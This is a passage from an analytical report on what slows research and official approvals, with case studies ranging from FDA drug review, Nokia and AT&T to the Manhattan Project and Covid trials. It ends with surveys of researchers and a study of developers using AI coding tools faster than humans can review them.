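The evidence on whether faster review makes drugs less safe is mixed. According to the General Accounting Office, companies withdrew 6 of the 193 new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 for safety reasons, and 9 of the 259 approved between 1993 and 2000. At the earlier rate, there would have been eight withdrawals in the later period, one fewer than the actual number. But few dangerous drugs have to be withdrawn, and withdrawal counts leave out the harm done by drugs that stay on sale. Mary Olson (2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster.

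Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or to need a severe warning than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data behind this finding. If the finding holds, the two parts of the 1992 bargain, more reviewers and target dates, may have had different effects. Adding reviewers can shorten the time an application waits before review, while a deadline can also shorten the review itself.

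Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The benefit is uncertain because it depends on how much the new drugs helped patients, but the harm would outweigh the benefit only if the benefit were less than half their lowest estimate.

### Environmental reviews

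Extra staff may help less when a delay comes from disputes between agencies, companies and local residents. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. These reviews can delay a laboratory or a rocket launch site, though most concern projects such as roads, pipelines and public land management. The most demanding reviews produce an environmental impact statement, often hundreds of pages long, but about 99% of projects need only a shorter review.

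The latest government-wide figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 statements. From 2019 to 2024, the median time from announcing a review to publishing the final statement fell from 3.6 years to 2.2 years, and the share that agencies finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%. A few reviews took far longer, including 15 that lasted between 13 and 14 years.

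The two-year deadline that Congress set in 2023 can't yet explain much of the improvement, because many of the reviews that agencies finished in 2024 began before then. The Council on Environmental Quality groups reviews by the year they ended, so a slow review begun in 2022 might not appear in its figures until 2028. Its figures also include periods when work stopped because a company changed its plans or ran out of money, so some of what looks like political delay is ordinary delay in the project itself. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for strong regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main reason a project is late.

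Writing the statement doesn't seem to take up most of the review time. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours limited government, reports that the median statement shrank from 490 pages in 2016 to about 312 in 2019. But the reviews that agencies finished in 2019 took a median of 3.6 years.

Agencies that save time on a review may lose it later in court. According to the R Street Institute, agencies that prepared statements quickly, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face a lawsuit, and longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. The Forest Service may instead attract lawsuits because people feel strongly about logging. But ACORE, which represents renewable energy companies, also complains that agencies lengthen their reviews to make them "litigation-proof", and points out that the official times leave out the years a lawsuit can add.

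The rules have since changed a good deal. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much review a project needs, and the National Law Review reports that lower courts have generally been quick to follow the decision. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its own regulations in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026) attributes the speed of the administration's overhaul to *Seven County* and another ruling that the council had no power to regulate.

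The Interior Department now plans to finish full impact statements within a month, and it has completed one of the shorter assessments in 14 days. It is too early to tell whether such speed is typical. In E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump's fossil energy permitting sprint*, Ted Boling, a lawyer at Perkins Coie, says the government has not released enough solid data to show whether permitting as a whole has become faster.

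### How quickly official delays can fall

These records are good evidence that political delays can shrink. Drug approval times fell by about 8% a year between 1993 and 2001, and environmental review times fell by about 9% a year between 2019 and 2024. At those rates, a delay halves in roughly seven or eight years, which matters to a company planning a ten-year project.

In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, AI research goes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. An official delay falling by 8% or 9% a year would shrink by only 12% to 14% in that time, so researchers would experience it as almost fixed.

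Governments can sometimes move much faster than this, as they did with vaccines during the pandemic. The attempt to cut the time for environmental statements from two years to a month would, if it works and the courts accept it, be a bigger improvement than any made over the previous fifteen years combined. But such changes need the support of somebody with enough power, and that can take a long time to get. The FDA's review backlog lasted for years before companies, Congress and the agency agreed on how to pay for more reviewers.

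Faster research would also give regulators more to review, which is why Cowen expects drug approval to become a bottleneck. User fees offer some protection, because the amount the FDA may collect can rise with its workload. But the agency would still have to find reviewers and train them, which takes many years for an expert in drug safety.

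## Case histories of slow and fast organisations

The history of a single organisation can sometimes show what delayed a particular project, which records of thousands of projects rarely do. Nokia, the Finnish company that made about half the world's smartphones in 2007, is unusually well documented because researchers interviewed people at many levels of the company soon after its phone business failed.

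### How bad news failed to reach the top at Nokia

*Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews from 2012 to 2014 with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and compared the answers with internal documents.

Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch in 2007, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every meeting of his executive group. According to Vuori and Huy, Nokia's problems developed afterwards, in four steps.

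1. Managers at different levels feared different things. Top managers feared competitors, and investors who might punish weak quarterly sales. Middle managers feared top managers and one another. The chairman had a reputation for shouting, and another executive once hit a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off it.
2. Top managers demanded touch-screen phones quickly. They did not admit publicly that Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, was inferior to Apple's, because they thought this would hurt sales and morale. Middle managers therefore felt the pressure without knowing how serious the threat was.
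3. Middle managers hid problems. One thought a deadline was impossible, felt his heart race at the idea of challenging it, and kept quiet. A software unit concealed its own delay in the hope that another unit would admit to one first.
4. Top managers, who had little knowledge of software, believed the reports and made plans based on them.

Nokia's false schedules did particular damage. Phones came out one or two years late, but in meetings they were always reported to be a month or two from completion. Nobody starts a six-month repair on a phone that seems two months from launch, although the repair would be an obvious choice if the launch were known to be 18 months away. Nokia therefore kept patching Symbian while it worked on 40 to 50 new products a year.

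Nokia's first touch-screen phone arrived in 2008, about a year and a half late. The N97, which was supposed to beat the iPhone, worked so badly in 2009 that one top manager called it a fiasco. Nokia's share of the smartphone market fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010. A new chief executive took over in September 2010 and turned to Microsoft for software five months later.

Small distortions can add up to a large one in a tall hierarchy. If four managers in a chain each understate the delay reported to them by 20%, a 12-month delay reaches the top as about five months. Pressure made this worse at Nokia. Managers who objected to a deadline lost responsibilities to colleagues who promised more, which is a form of influence activity, so each demand for speed made the reports less reliable.

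Vuori and Huy reject several other explanations, including a lack of channels for reporting problems, since Nokia's software units dealt with top managers both formally and informally. Their argument that middle managers acted more from fear than from calculated self-interest is less convincing, because it relies on the managers' own accounts of their motives. One manager compared his silence to putting off a visit to the dentist. But someone who expects to lose his job for being honest has reason both to be afraid and to calculate, and either motive delays bad news.

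Fear alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Vuori and Huy point out that Steve Jobs also frightened his managers at Apple, but he knew the iPhone well enough that they couldn't easily mislead him. More technical knowledge among top managers might therefore have helped as much as a gentler atmosphere.

In *The curse of agility* (2021), Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues blame Nokia's choices of technology and organisational design rather than attributes such as fear. The University of Jyväskylä's summary of their research, *Nokia ran out of time and patience*, describes how a belief in "strategic agility" led to constant change and internal competition, which slowed the company down. This account is partly compatible with Vuori and Huy's, because reorganisations forced people at Nokia to reapply for their own jobs, which Vuori and Huy identify as one cause of fear.

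### Why AT&T kept its operators

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry for most of the twentieth century, took even longer to change. It relied on operators who connected calls by hand, and by the 1920s they made up more than half its workforce. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. According to a history from the Richmond Fed, a branch of the American central bank, AT&T's Bell System did not reply when he offered to sell it the technology. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

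Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute part of AT&T's early delay in automating to the many other activities that depended on its operators, who also wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers. Customers asked for exchanges by name, and they could not dial those names until AT&T put letters beside the numbers. The company also needed new telephones, new directories and more mechanics, and it had to teach millions of people to dial.

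Their model shows why a company might reject a machine that does its own task more cheaply. For example, an activity might cost 85 cents when people do both the switching and the work connected with it, and 65 cents when machines do both. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 90 cents, because machine switching fits badly with manual work. The company therefore loses money if it starts with the switching, but gains if it automates everything at once and the equipment is cheap enough.

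This friction accounts for much less of the 90 years than it first appears to. Automatic switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917, so some of the first 30 years went into making the technology work. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the next 60 years more to the economics of small markets. A network of 1,000 telephones has about half a million possible connections, while one of 45,000 has more than a billion, so operators became especially expensive in large cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some automatic switching, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500.

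Market size can't be the whole explanation either. Some independent companies adopted Strowger's system early in small rural exchanges, where they struggled to provide operators around the clock. According to the Richmond Fed, Bell managers also valued the flexibility and personal service of human operators. But Britain's state-owned telephone service took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991, so AT&T was not alone in being slow.

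Most of this was adoption rather than research, but new research tools can run into the same problem. A robot that runs tests ten times as fast is of little use if the labels, safety rules and analysis software are all designed for a technician. Much of the effort goes into the first change. Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it could repeat the procedure in other cities.

### Permission to use a company's own data

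Sarah Constantin, who worked for the software company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, describes a more everyday kind of delay in *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (Constantin, 2024). She writes that a supplier may find it easier to make a multimillion-dollar sale than to get the data it needs to deliver the product. Security rules in different departments can contradict one another. Staff may fear that the new software will replace them or make their work look bad, or may not want to help a rival department.

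Getting the data does not guarantee that anybody will use the results. At one customer, about ten data scientists worked on a single risk score for another department. The head of that department did not trust statistics and discarded the score, so faster analysis would not have helped.

Cleaning data can also require talking to people. If two columns are identical, they may be copies of one sensor's readings or come from two sensors that happened to agree that day. The answer depends on the machine in the factory, so better software may not remove the need to ask someone who knows the machine.

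Constantin finds that the time needed for both negotiation and cleaning grows in proportion to the amount of data. If a project needs 20 sources, and each takes three weeks to negotiate and two to clean, one team handling them in turn would need 100 weeks. Software that cleaned the data instantly would cut this to 60 weeks, while one instruction from the chief executive to share everything might save more. Sharing some of the data would be a bad idea, though, since chip makers have good reason to fear industrial espionage.

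Her account draws on her own experience, not a systematic study. Her disappointing tests of AI for data cleaning date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Some readers replied that AI could avoid established companies by using public data or running its own experiments, and that companies could give AI agents the access they already give employees. Another reader pointed out that in banks somebody usually has to sign for each permission and would have to accept responsibility for what an agent did. These replies suggest that a new laboratory could avoid much of the delay that an old company with valuable private data would still face.

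### Several routes to one bomb

The American atomic bomb project had both a slow period and a fast one. In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), Richard Rhodes describes how a government committee on uranium began work in October 1939 with a first grant of only $6,000. In the summer of 1941, British scientists sent a report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The committee's chairman locked it in his safe without showing it to the other members. The physicist Mark Oliphant discovered this on a visit from Britain in August and began lobbying more influential scientists.

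The army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within days he had secured the highest priority for materials and approved the purchase of a large site in Tennessee. He reported to a committee of only a few people, and most of Congress did not know what it was paying for. The first test of an atomic bomb took place on 16 July 1945, 34 months after his appointment.

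In 1942 nobody knew the best way to make the material for a bomb. Scientists were considering three methods of separating the useful form of uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. Their leaders recommended pursuing all five, but dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, within months. Groves began building a huge plant for another, gaseous diffusion, before anyone had made a good enough filter for it. In 1944 he added thermal diffusion, and he ran three kinds of plant in series to produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

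Pursuing several methods at once can save time, but it costs more. If each of three methods takes two years and has an independent 50% chance of working, trying all three together gives an 88% chance of success after two years. Trying them one after another gives the same chance but could take six years. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, most of it for the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Few research projects have the budget to pursue several methods at once in this way.

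Bad news also reached the leadership faster at the Los Alamos laboratory than at Nokia. In spring 1944, Emilio Segrè's group there found that plutonium from reactors would set off the planned gun-type bomb too early. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was a physicist and could judge the finding for himself. He abandoned the design in July and reorganised the laboratory around a different one, which was ready to test a year later.

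The Manhattan Project still had friction, some of which its director, Leslie Groves, created. He allowed most workers to know only what they needed for their own jobs, and the physicist Leo Szilard complained that this secrecy delayed the work. Removing other people's power to block the project also did lasting harm. Some families in Tennessee had only weeks to leave their homes, and the government is still cleaning up radioactive waste at the plutonium site in Washington state.

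### Vaccines and treatments in 2020

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and the American regulator authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine 335 days later. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which commentators often cite as the previous record, took about four years. The organisers of the Covid vaccine effort saved time, but some steps had a minimum length.

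| Kind of step | Examples | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped | Companies planned and began large trials while still following people in the small ones; regulators read results as they arrived | A bad early result could have wasted the later work |
| Funded at risk | Governments and companies paid for factories and doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked | Money spent on vaccines that failed |
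| Hard to shorten | Three weeks between Pfizer's doses, time for participants to catch the virus, and about two months of safety follow-up | Some of the delay remained regardless of money or urgency |

The main trial of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine began 198 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer applied for authorisation 116 days later, and the regulator decided in 21 days. In 2001, the median for standard new drugs was about 14 months. An instant decision on the vaccine would have made the whole process only about 7% faster.

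The gap between doses plus the two-month follow-up took about 80 of the 335 days. Even if everything else had been instant, a vaccine tested under the same rules could have arrived only about four times as fast. That limit was partly a human choice, because regulators chose two months of follow-up instead of one or six, but nobody could have observed two months of side effects in less time. The 335 days don't include years of earlier research on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, which gave the companies much of what they needed.

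The American government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six vaccines. The regulator authorised two in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two. As with the atomic bomb, organisers could tolerate failures because they pursued several approaches at once.

RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for Covid, was fast mainly because it was simple. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. Busy hospital staff had to fill in only short forms, and the organisers collected much of the remaining data from existing health records. They could also add or drop treatments without starting a new trial.

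On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the first patient joined, the organisers of the RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2021) reported that 29% of patients on ventilators who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. The organisers could not shorten the 28-day follow-up, but they could recruit thousands of patients at the same time.

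Researchers elsewhere faced the same emergency and achieved much less. *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), by Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, two officials at the American regulator, examined nearly 2,900 treatment groups in Covid trials and found that only about 5% were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. Many hospitals had started their own small trials, often of the same drugs. They could start quickly because they did not have to agree with anyone else, but together they learned less than they could have from a few large trials. Coordination took some effort to arrange, but it made research faster in this case.

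### Fast decisions that use more information

Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) compared eight computer firms in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* and found that leaders who decided faster considered more facts and options. She interviewed the firms' top managers about major decisions, such as whether to launch a product or change strategy. The fast firms took up to four months over a decision, while the slow ones took at least six and often more than a year.

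Managers at the fast firms used more information, most of it current. They looked at orders, cash and engineering progress every week or every day, so they already understood the business when a decision came up. Managers at the slow firms relied more on plans and forecasts. The fast firms also compared several options at once, while the slow ones tended to study one option and look for another only after it had failed.

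Managers at the fast firms tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the decision. Managers at the slow firms often waited until everyone agreed or a deadline forced them to choose. The slow firms' experience fits Buchanan and Tullock's argument that agreement becomes much harder to reach when nearly everyone must consent.

Eight firms are too few to show how common this pattern is. The fast firms also performed better, and success may have made it easier for their managers to agree. But the comparison includes both slow and fast firms, so it can show differences that a history of one success cannot. It is good evidence that firms can be fast without ignoring information.

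The study also gives an idea of how much time better habits can save. A firm that made its major decisions in four months instead of a year would be deciding three times as fast.

### What the fast projects had in common

The bomb project, the vaccine programmes and RECOVERY all had a clear goal, plenty of money or staff for the work, and an emergency that made delay look dangerous. Leaders could also overrule or hurry people who would normally have had a say. These cases do not show that any research organisation with the same advantages would be fast.

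Nokia shows that money, urgency and concentrated authority do not ensure speed. The New Economy's *Stuck on repeat* reports that the company spent €5.6 billion on research and development in 2007. It also developed two operating systems in parallel. Its leaders wanted a phone to match the iPhone and were frightened of failure, and middle managers rarely dared to refuse them. This urgency and authority seem to have made subordinates less honest in what they reported to the leaders.

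One likely difference is how easily leaders could find out when something was not working. Segrè's measurements were hard to dispute, and Oppenheimer understood them. In Pfizer's trial, neither the participants nor the doctors treating them knew who had received the vaccine, so an ambitious manager could not easily make the results look better. Nokia's leaders had to rely on progress reports from people who might lose their positions for telling the truth.

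It was also easier to tell whether the fast projects had met their goals. A test shows whether a bomb works, and researchers running a drug trial can count deaths. But a good phone has to satisfy millions of customers with different tastes, and much basic research has no agreed measure of success. The fast projects' methods probably work best when a problem is already well defined.

### How long an emergency can last

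Emergency priority works by making other work wait. Groves's project could take scarce materials ahead of other wartime users because most had lower priority. British hospitals paused many other studies in 2020, partly so that staff could work on Covid. An organisation can speed up a few projects this way but not all its research at once, because if every project had top priority, none would go ahead of the others.

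People are also less willing to accept long hours, secrecy and orders once the danger has passed. Many Los Alamos scientists left within months of the end of the war. Landowners, regulators and legislators will want to regain their influence over decisions too, and they may have good reason, since emergency projects can leave questions about safety or fairness unresolved.

Some of the savings can last because they don't depend on an emergency. RECOVERY went on to test treatments for influenza and other kinds of pneumonia using the same simple design. Companies can keep overlapping the stages of a trial if someone will pay for the occasional failure. Nokia also changed how its leaders made decisions. In *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) describe how other groups at Nokia helped top managers control their emotional reactions as the company moved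 from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013.

### Choosing cases by how they ended

Writers usually choose these cases because they already know how the projects ended. Suppose ten of 100 emergency projects succeed, and nine of the ten successes and 81 of the 90 failures had a powerful leader. The proportion is 90% in both groups, so powerful leaders made no difference, but a reader who knows only the successes could mistake powerful leadership for the reason they succeeded.

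Knowing the outcome can also change how people remember events. Vuori and Huy began their interviews about two years after Nokia had replaced its chief executive, when middle managers had good reason to blame their superiors. Some older evidence supports the managers' accounts, including a 2007 newspaper article about fear inside the company. Vuori and Huy also sent their findings to 331 former managers and received 37 replies, 34 of which confirmed the findings. This is weak support, because managers who disagreed may not have bothered to answer.

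Historians can also miss decisions that were never made. In *Near-Histories and Strategy Emergence*, Lamberg, Vaara and colleagues (2026) study two episodes at Nokia in which an expected decision was never made but still had serious consequences. For example, a research group could lose six months waiting for a merger that falls through, and the company's history may never mention the merger.

One vaccine took 335 days, which shows that development doesn't have to take the usual ten years or more. It doesn't show how often the same methods would work. To find that out, researchers would also need to study the emergency projects that used those methods and failed, many of which left few records and have not been studied by historians.

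## What researchers say holds them back

Surveys can reach thousands of researchers, most of whom never work on a project famous enough for a historian to study. They can also cover delays that leave few records, such as weekends spent on grant applications. But the results depend on what people remember and who replies.

### Time spent on administration

The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP) is a group of American universities and federal agencies that tries to reduce the paperwork attached to government research money. It has surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects three times. Masucci (2025), in *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*, reports that project leaders spent 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements in both of the first two surveys, and 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week, in the latest, in 2018.

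If project leaders got all of that time back, they would have about 80% more time for research. Their projects would probably speed up by less, because students and technicians do much of the laboratory work. The figure also leaves out time spent waiting. A biologist might need only a day to apply for permission to use mice, then wait two months for the answer. So the surveys are better evidence of how much working time administration takes than of how long it delays research.

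Leaders of projects with animal or human subjects reported a heavier administrative load, but part of their paperwork protects those subjects. In preliminary results from 2018, summarised by the University of Miami (2018), rules on animal research ranked first for change, with 40% of respondents calling them a high priority. The FDP is developing an online library where universities can share standard descriptions of animal procedures, which could save writing time without removing the review. Leaders with money from more than one agency also reported a heavier load. Agencies have different rules on conflicts of interest and on sharing results, and the benefit of these differences to researchers or the public is less clear.

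*The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that the FDP invited 23,325 project leaders to take the first survey and 6,081 (26%) answered. People who resent paperwork may have been more likely to answer, although the busiest may not have had time. If those who did not answer spent 30% of their research time on administration, the true average was about 33% instead of 42%. The two-point rise by 2018 is statistically significant, but a change in who chose to answer could still explain it.

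Masucci attributes the growing burden partly to regulation, citing a 172% increase in new and changed rules between 2013 and 2023. Time spent rose much less between 2012 and 2018, which suggests that the number of rules is a poor guide to how much time they take, although the two periods only partly overlap.

### Money with fewer conditions

Cowen helped to found Fast Grants, a programme that in 2020 began funding Covid research within days of receiving applications. According to RealKM (2021), the programme received 4,000 serious applications in its first week and awarded more than 260 grants over the year. The organisers later surveyed recipients, and 81 replied. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 57% of respondents spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and that 78% would change their research "a lot" if they could spend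 their existing funding without constraints.

The first figure implies that applications take up at least 14% of working time on average, even if the other 43% spent no time on them. This time is friction because scientists spend it trying to persuade funders, and much of it goes into applications that fail. Fast Grants received about 15 applications for every grant it awarded. At that rate, a form that takes ten working days to complete uses 150 days of scientists' time per grant, while one that takes half a day uses about eight.

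The 78% figure is about what scientists would study, not how fast they would work. The changes they mentioned most included making their projects more ambitious, and more ambitious projects may well take longer. The scientists were also an unusual group, since all of them had applied to a programme known for its speed. The people asking the questions had also just funded them.

In a nationally representative survey, academic researchers were asked how a hypothetical grant, with randomly varied terms, would affect their research strategy. The effects of grant design were small overall, and longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. These results are less dramatic than those of the Fast Grants survey, but the two may be compatible, because changing one grant leaves most of a scientist's incentives unchanged, while the Fast Grants survey was about all of a scientist's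 existing money. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that some of them hurry mainly to win the next grant. Easier funding could therefore reduce the pressure to rush research, as well as giving scientists more time for it.

### What might limit faster biomedical research

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 estimates of how much AI and automation speed up particular research tasks. Current tools seemed to about double the speed of work. The most impressive cases suggested that future systems could do mental work 100 times as fast and physical laboratory work 25 times as fast. Many of these cases are single tasks, such as writing an encyclopedia-style article on a scientific topic in eight minutes instead of 10 to 40 hours.

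They applied these figures to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months go to biological processes, such as cell growth, that nobody can speed up. The project becomes ten times as fast and takes 3.6 months, and the three fixed months make up 83% of that time.

This calculation assumes that approvals also become 100 times as fast. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. If approval still took that long, and nothing else could happen in the meantime, the project would last five to eight months, which is about 4.5 to 7 times as fast as before instead of ten times.

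They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers what would prevent such large accelerations. Each had led a project that was published in a leading journal. The eight rated 12 possible limits, and the table shows nine of them. One person did not rate infrastructure.

| Possible limit | Major or crucial | Moderate | Minor or insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation by the scientific community | 6 | 2 | 0 |
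| Human ethical judgement | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Biological and physical time | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to good data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Institutions adapting their procedures | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human accountability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Human choice of goals | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Resources and infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coordination and consensus | 2 | 5 | 1 |

"Coordination and consensus" meant delays while collaborators, committees, editors and regulators communicate, deliberate and agree. Most of the eight researchers considered it a moderate limit. Scoring the answers from 1 ("insignificant") to 5 ("crucial") gives it an average of 3.25, compared with 3.5 for both biological time and data, and 3.1 for infrastructure. These differences are too small to mean much with eight people. Even if the eight were a random sample, the share of such researchers who consider coordination a major or crucial limit could be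 from about 3% to 65%.

The instructions probably lowered the rating for coordination, because they described a future in which some of the friction had already gone: ethics committees, reviewers and editors also have powerful AI and try to delegate work to it where appropriate. The questionnaire also listed ethical judgement, accountability and institutional change separately, although waiting for a person to judge a plan or take responsibility for it is friction too. At least half of the eight respondents rated each of these three as a major or crucial limit. The coordination rating alone therefore understates how prominent limits that come from people were in the answers.

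Assimilation received the highest ratings. The eight experts were asked how far research would be held back by the rate at which scientists can absorb, check and build on a vastly larger number of results, and two of them considered this only a moderate limit. The study's abstract therefore overstates the result when it reports that all eight identified the assimilation of new tools as a critical bottleneck. It also refers to tools, although the question was about findings.

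Respondents were not asked to explain each rating, and none of them explained this one in the written comments. A likely reason is that faster tools produce more results without giving anyone more time to read them. If a biologist reads five papers a week and her field starts publishing ten times as many as before, she will miss far more of what matters to her. She may repeat an experiment somebody else has already done, or rely on a mistaken result nobody had time to check.

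AI could read and check many of those papers for her. Where AI systems also choose the next experiment, research may not have to wait for her to understand the last one. If people absorb findings slowly, that would then affect how well they can direct the research more than how fast it goes.

### Interviews with AI researchers

AI researchers seem to worry less about organisational limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 experts in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could automate AI research. Only 14% of the 182 people they invited took part. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were at universities.

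Participants mentioned possible constraints in 16 of the interviews. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Participants also disagreed about how capable AI must become before it can keep improving itself without help. Field and colleagues do not list meetings, approvals or internal politics among the constraints.

Two participants did describe human time as a limit, though both regarded it as temporary. A scientist at a leading AI company called it "a very key constraint on progress", but expected it to disappear once AI could evaluate its own answers. A professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck when AI could carry out whole research cycles, and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means".

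The interviews are weak evidence that organisational limits don't matter, because the interviewers asked little that would bring them up. When they asked about organisations, it was mainly whether companies would release such AI systems or keep them for their own use, and whether colleagues discussed the subject. They also defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually needs no human intervention, so participants who accepted that definition had little reason to mention organisational limits.

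In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. This concern is close to Forethought's view of slow institutions.

The choice of participants probably affected the list of constraints. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. A single person also sorted the answers into themes, and someone else might have counted a remark about human oversight as an organisational limit.

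### Delays that researchers cause themselves

Researchers may notice delays caused by administrators more easily than delays they cause themselves. The 2018 FDP survey drew more than 1,000 comments about government agencies and another 1,000 about universities. But its questions were about administrative requirements, so the answers were unlikely to mention delays caused by other researchers, such as a student's wait for her supervisor to read a draft.

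Peer review, in which researchers check one another's papers before a journal publishes them, is one delay that researchers create. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which it took 17 weeks, and another in which a reviewer spent about six hours on a paper in each round. Most of the 17 weeks must therefore go into finding reviewers, waiting for them to start and revising the paper. One of the eight biomedical researchers wrote that AI could not change the speed of peer review or of co-authors' replies.

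The eight estimated that publication had taken about 14 months of their projects, which lasted six years on average, and that ethics approval and permits had taken only about two months. If these steps stayed that slow and everything else became instant, a project could go at most 4.6 times as fast. If only ethics approval and permits stayed slow, the limit would be about 32 times. The higher limit may better describe the pace of discovery, because scientists can often read a paper online months before a journal publishes it.

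Another of the eight described a project that spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing because of project management mistakes. A log of waiting times or a survey of paperwork would not have revealed the problem, since everyone was busy in the laboratory. The respondent doubted that AI with no better than human judgement would avoid such mistakes, and pointed out that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster.

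### Imagining work organised differently

The biomedical researchers judged the limits by thinking about a project they had led. This made the task concrete, but it may have encouraged them to imagine faster tools with the same steps and committees. Someone who remembers waiting a month for each approval may not think of reorganising the work so that it needs fewer approvals.

Hebenstreit and colleagues left such changes out of their estimates because they wanted to know how much AI could speed up research as scientists do it now. Their results are therefore more useful for predicting the next few years than for judging whether friction permanently limits how fast research can go.

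People can also underestimate future frictions, because it is easier to picture AI checking an ethics application in seconds than to foresee the arguments over who is responsible when it misses something. The respondent whose project lost 12 months called accountability a crucial limit, but added that it depends on whether society is willing to give up control. The same person expected large gains from having AI coordinate many projects, comparing today's laboratories to an old family bookshop and future ones to Amazon, but advised against giving these predictions much weight. Employees at Anthropic who have estimated their own speed-up from AI could draw on their experience of working with it.

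## Companies where AI does much of the research work

If waiting for people holds research back, the delays should show up first in companies that leave much of their research and programming to AI. The most detailed records come from an ordinary software company, but the research most relevant to the debate happens at AI companies, which publish far less about how they work.

### A target of twice the output

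In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure this in merged pull requests, which are proposed software changes that have been added to the product, usually after colleagues check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

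The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The announcement itself had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience, so the company took ten months to reach its target even though it did not limit staff spending on AI tools.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then compared that change with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, which is plausible, but developers also chose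 when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Nobody measured how useful the extra code was. Bug fixes increased more than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

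### What happened to the reviewers

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company dealt with this.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with written comments | 39% | 21% |
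| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages imply that each reviewer did only slightly more careful reviewing. In early 2025, about 390 of every 1,000 pull requests received written comments from a person. By April 2026, there were 3,100 pull requests for every 1,000 in early 2025, and about 650 of them received comments. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each one commented on only about 11% more pull requests than before. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, the same reviewers could have handled about 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times.

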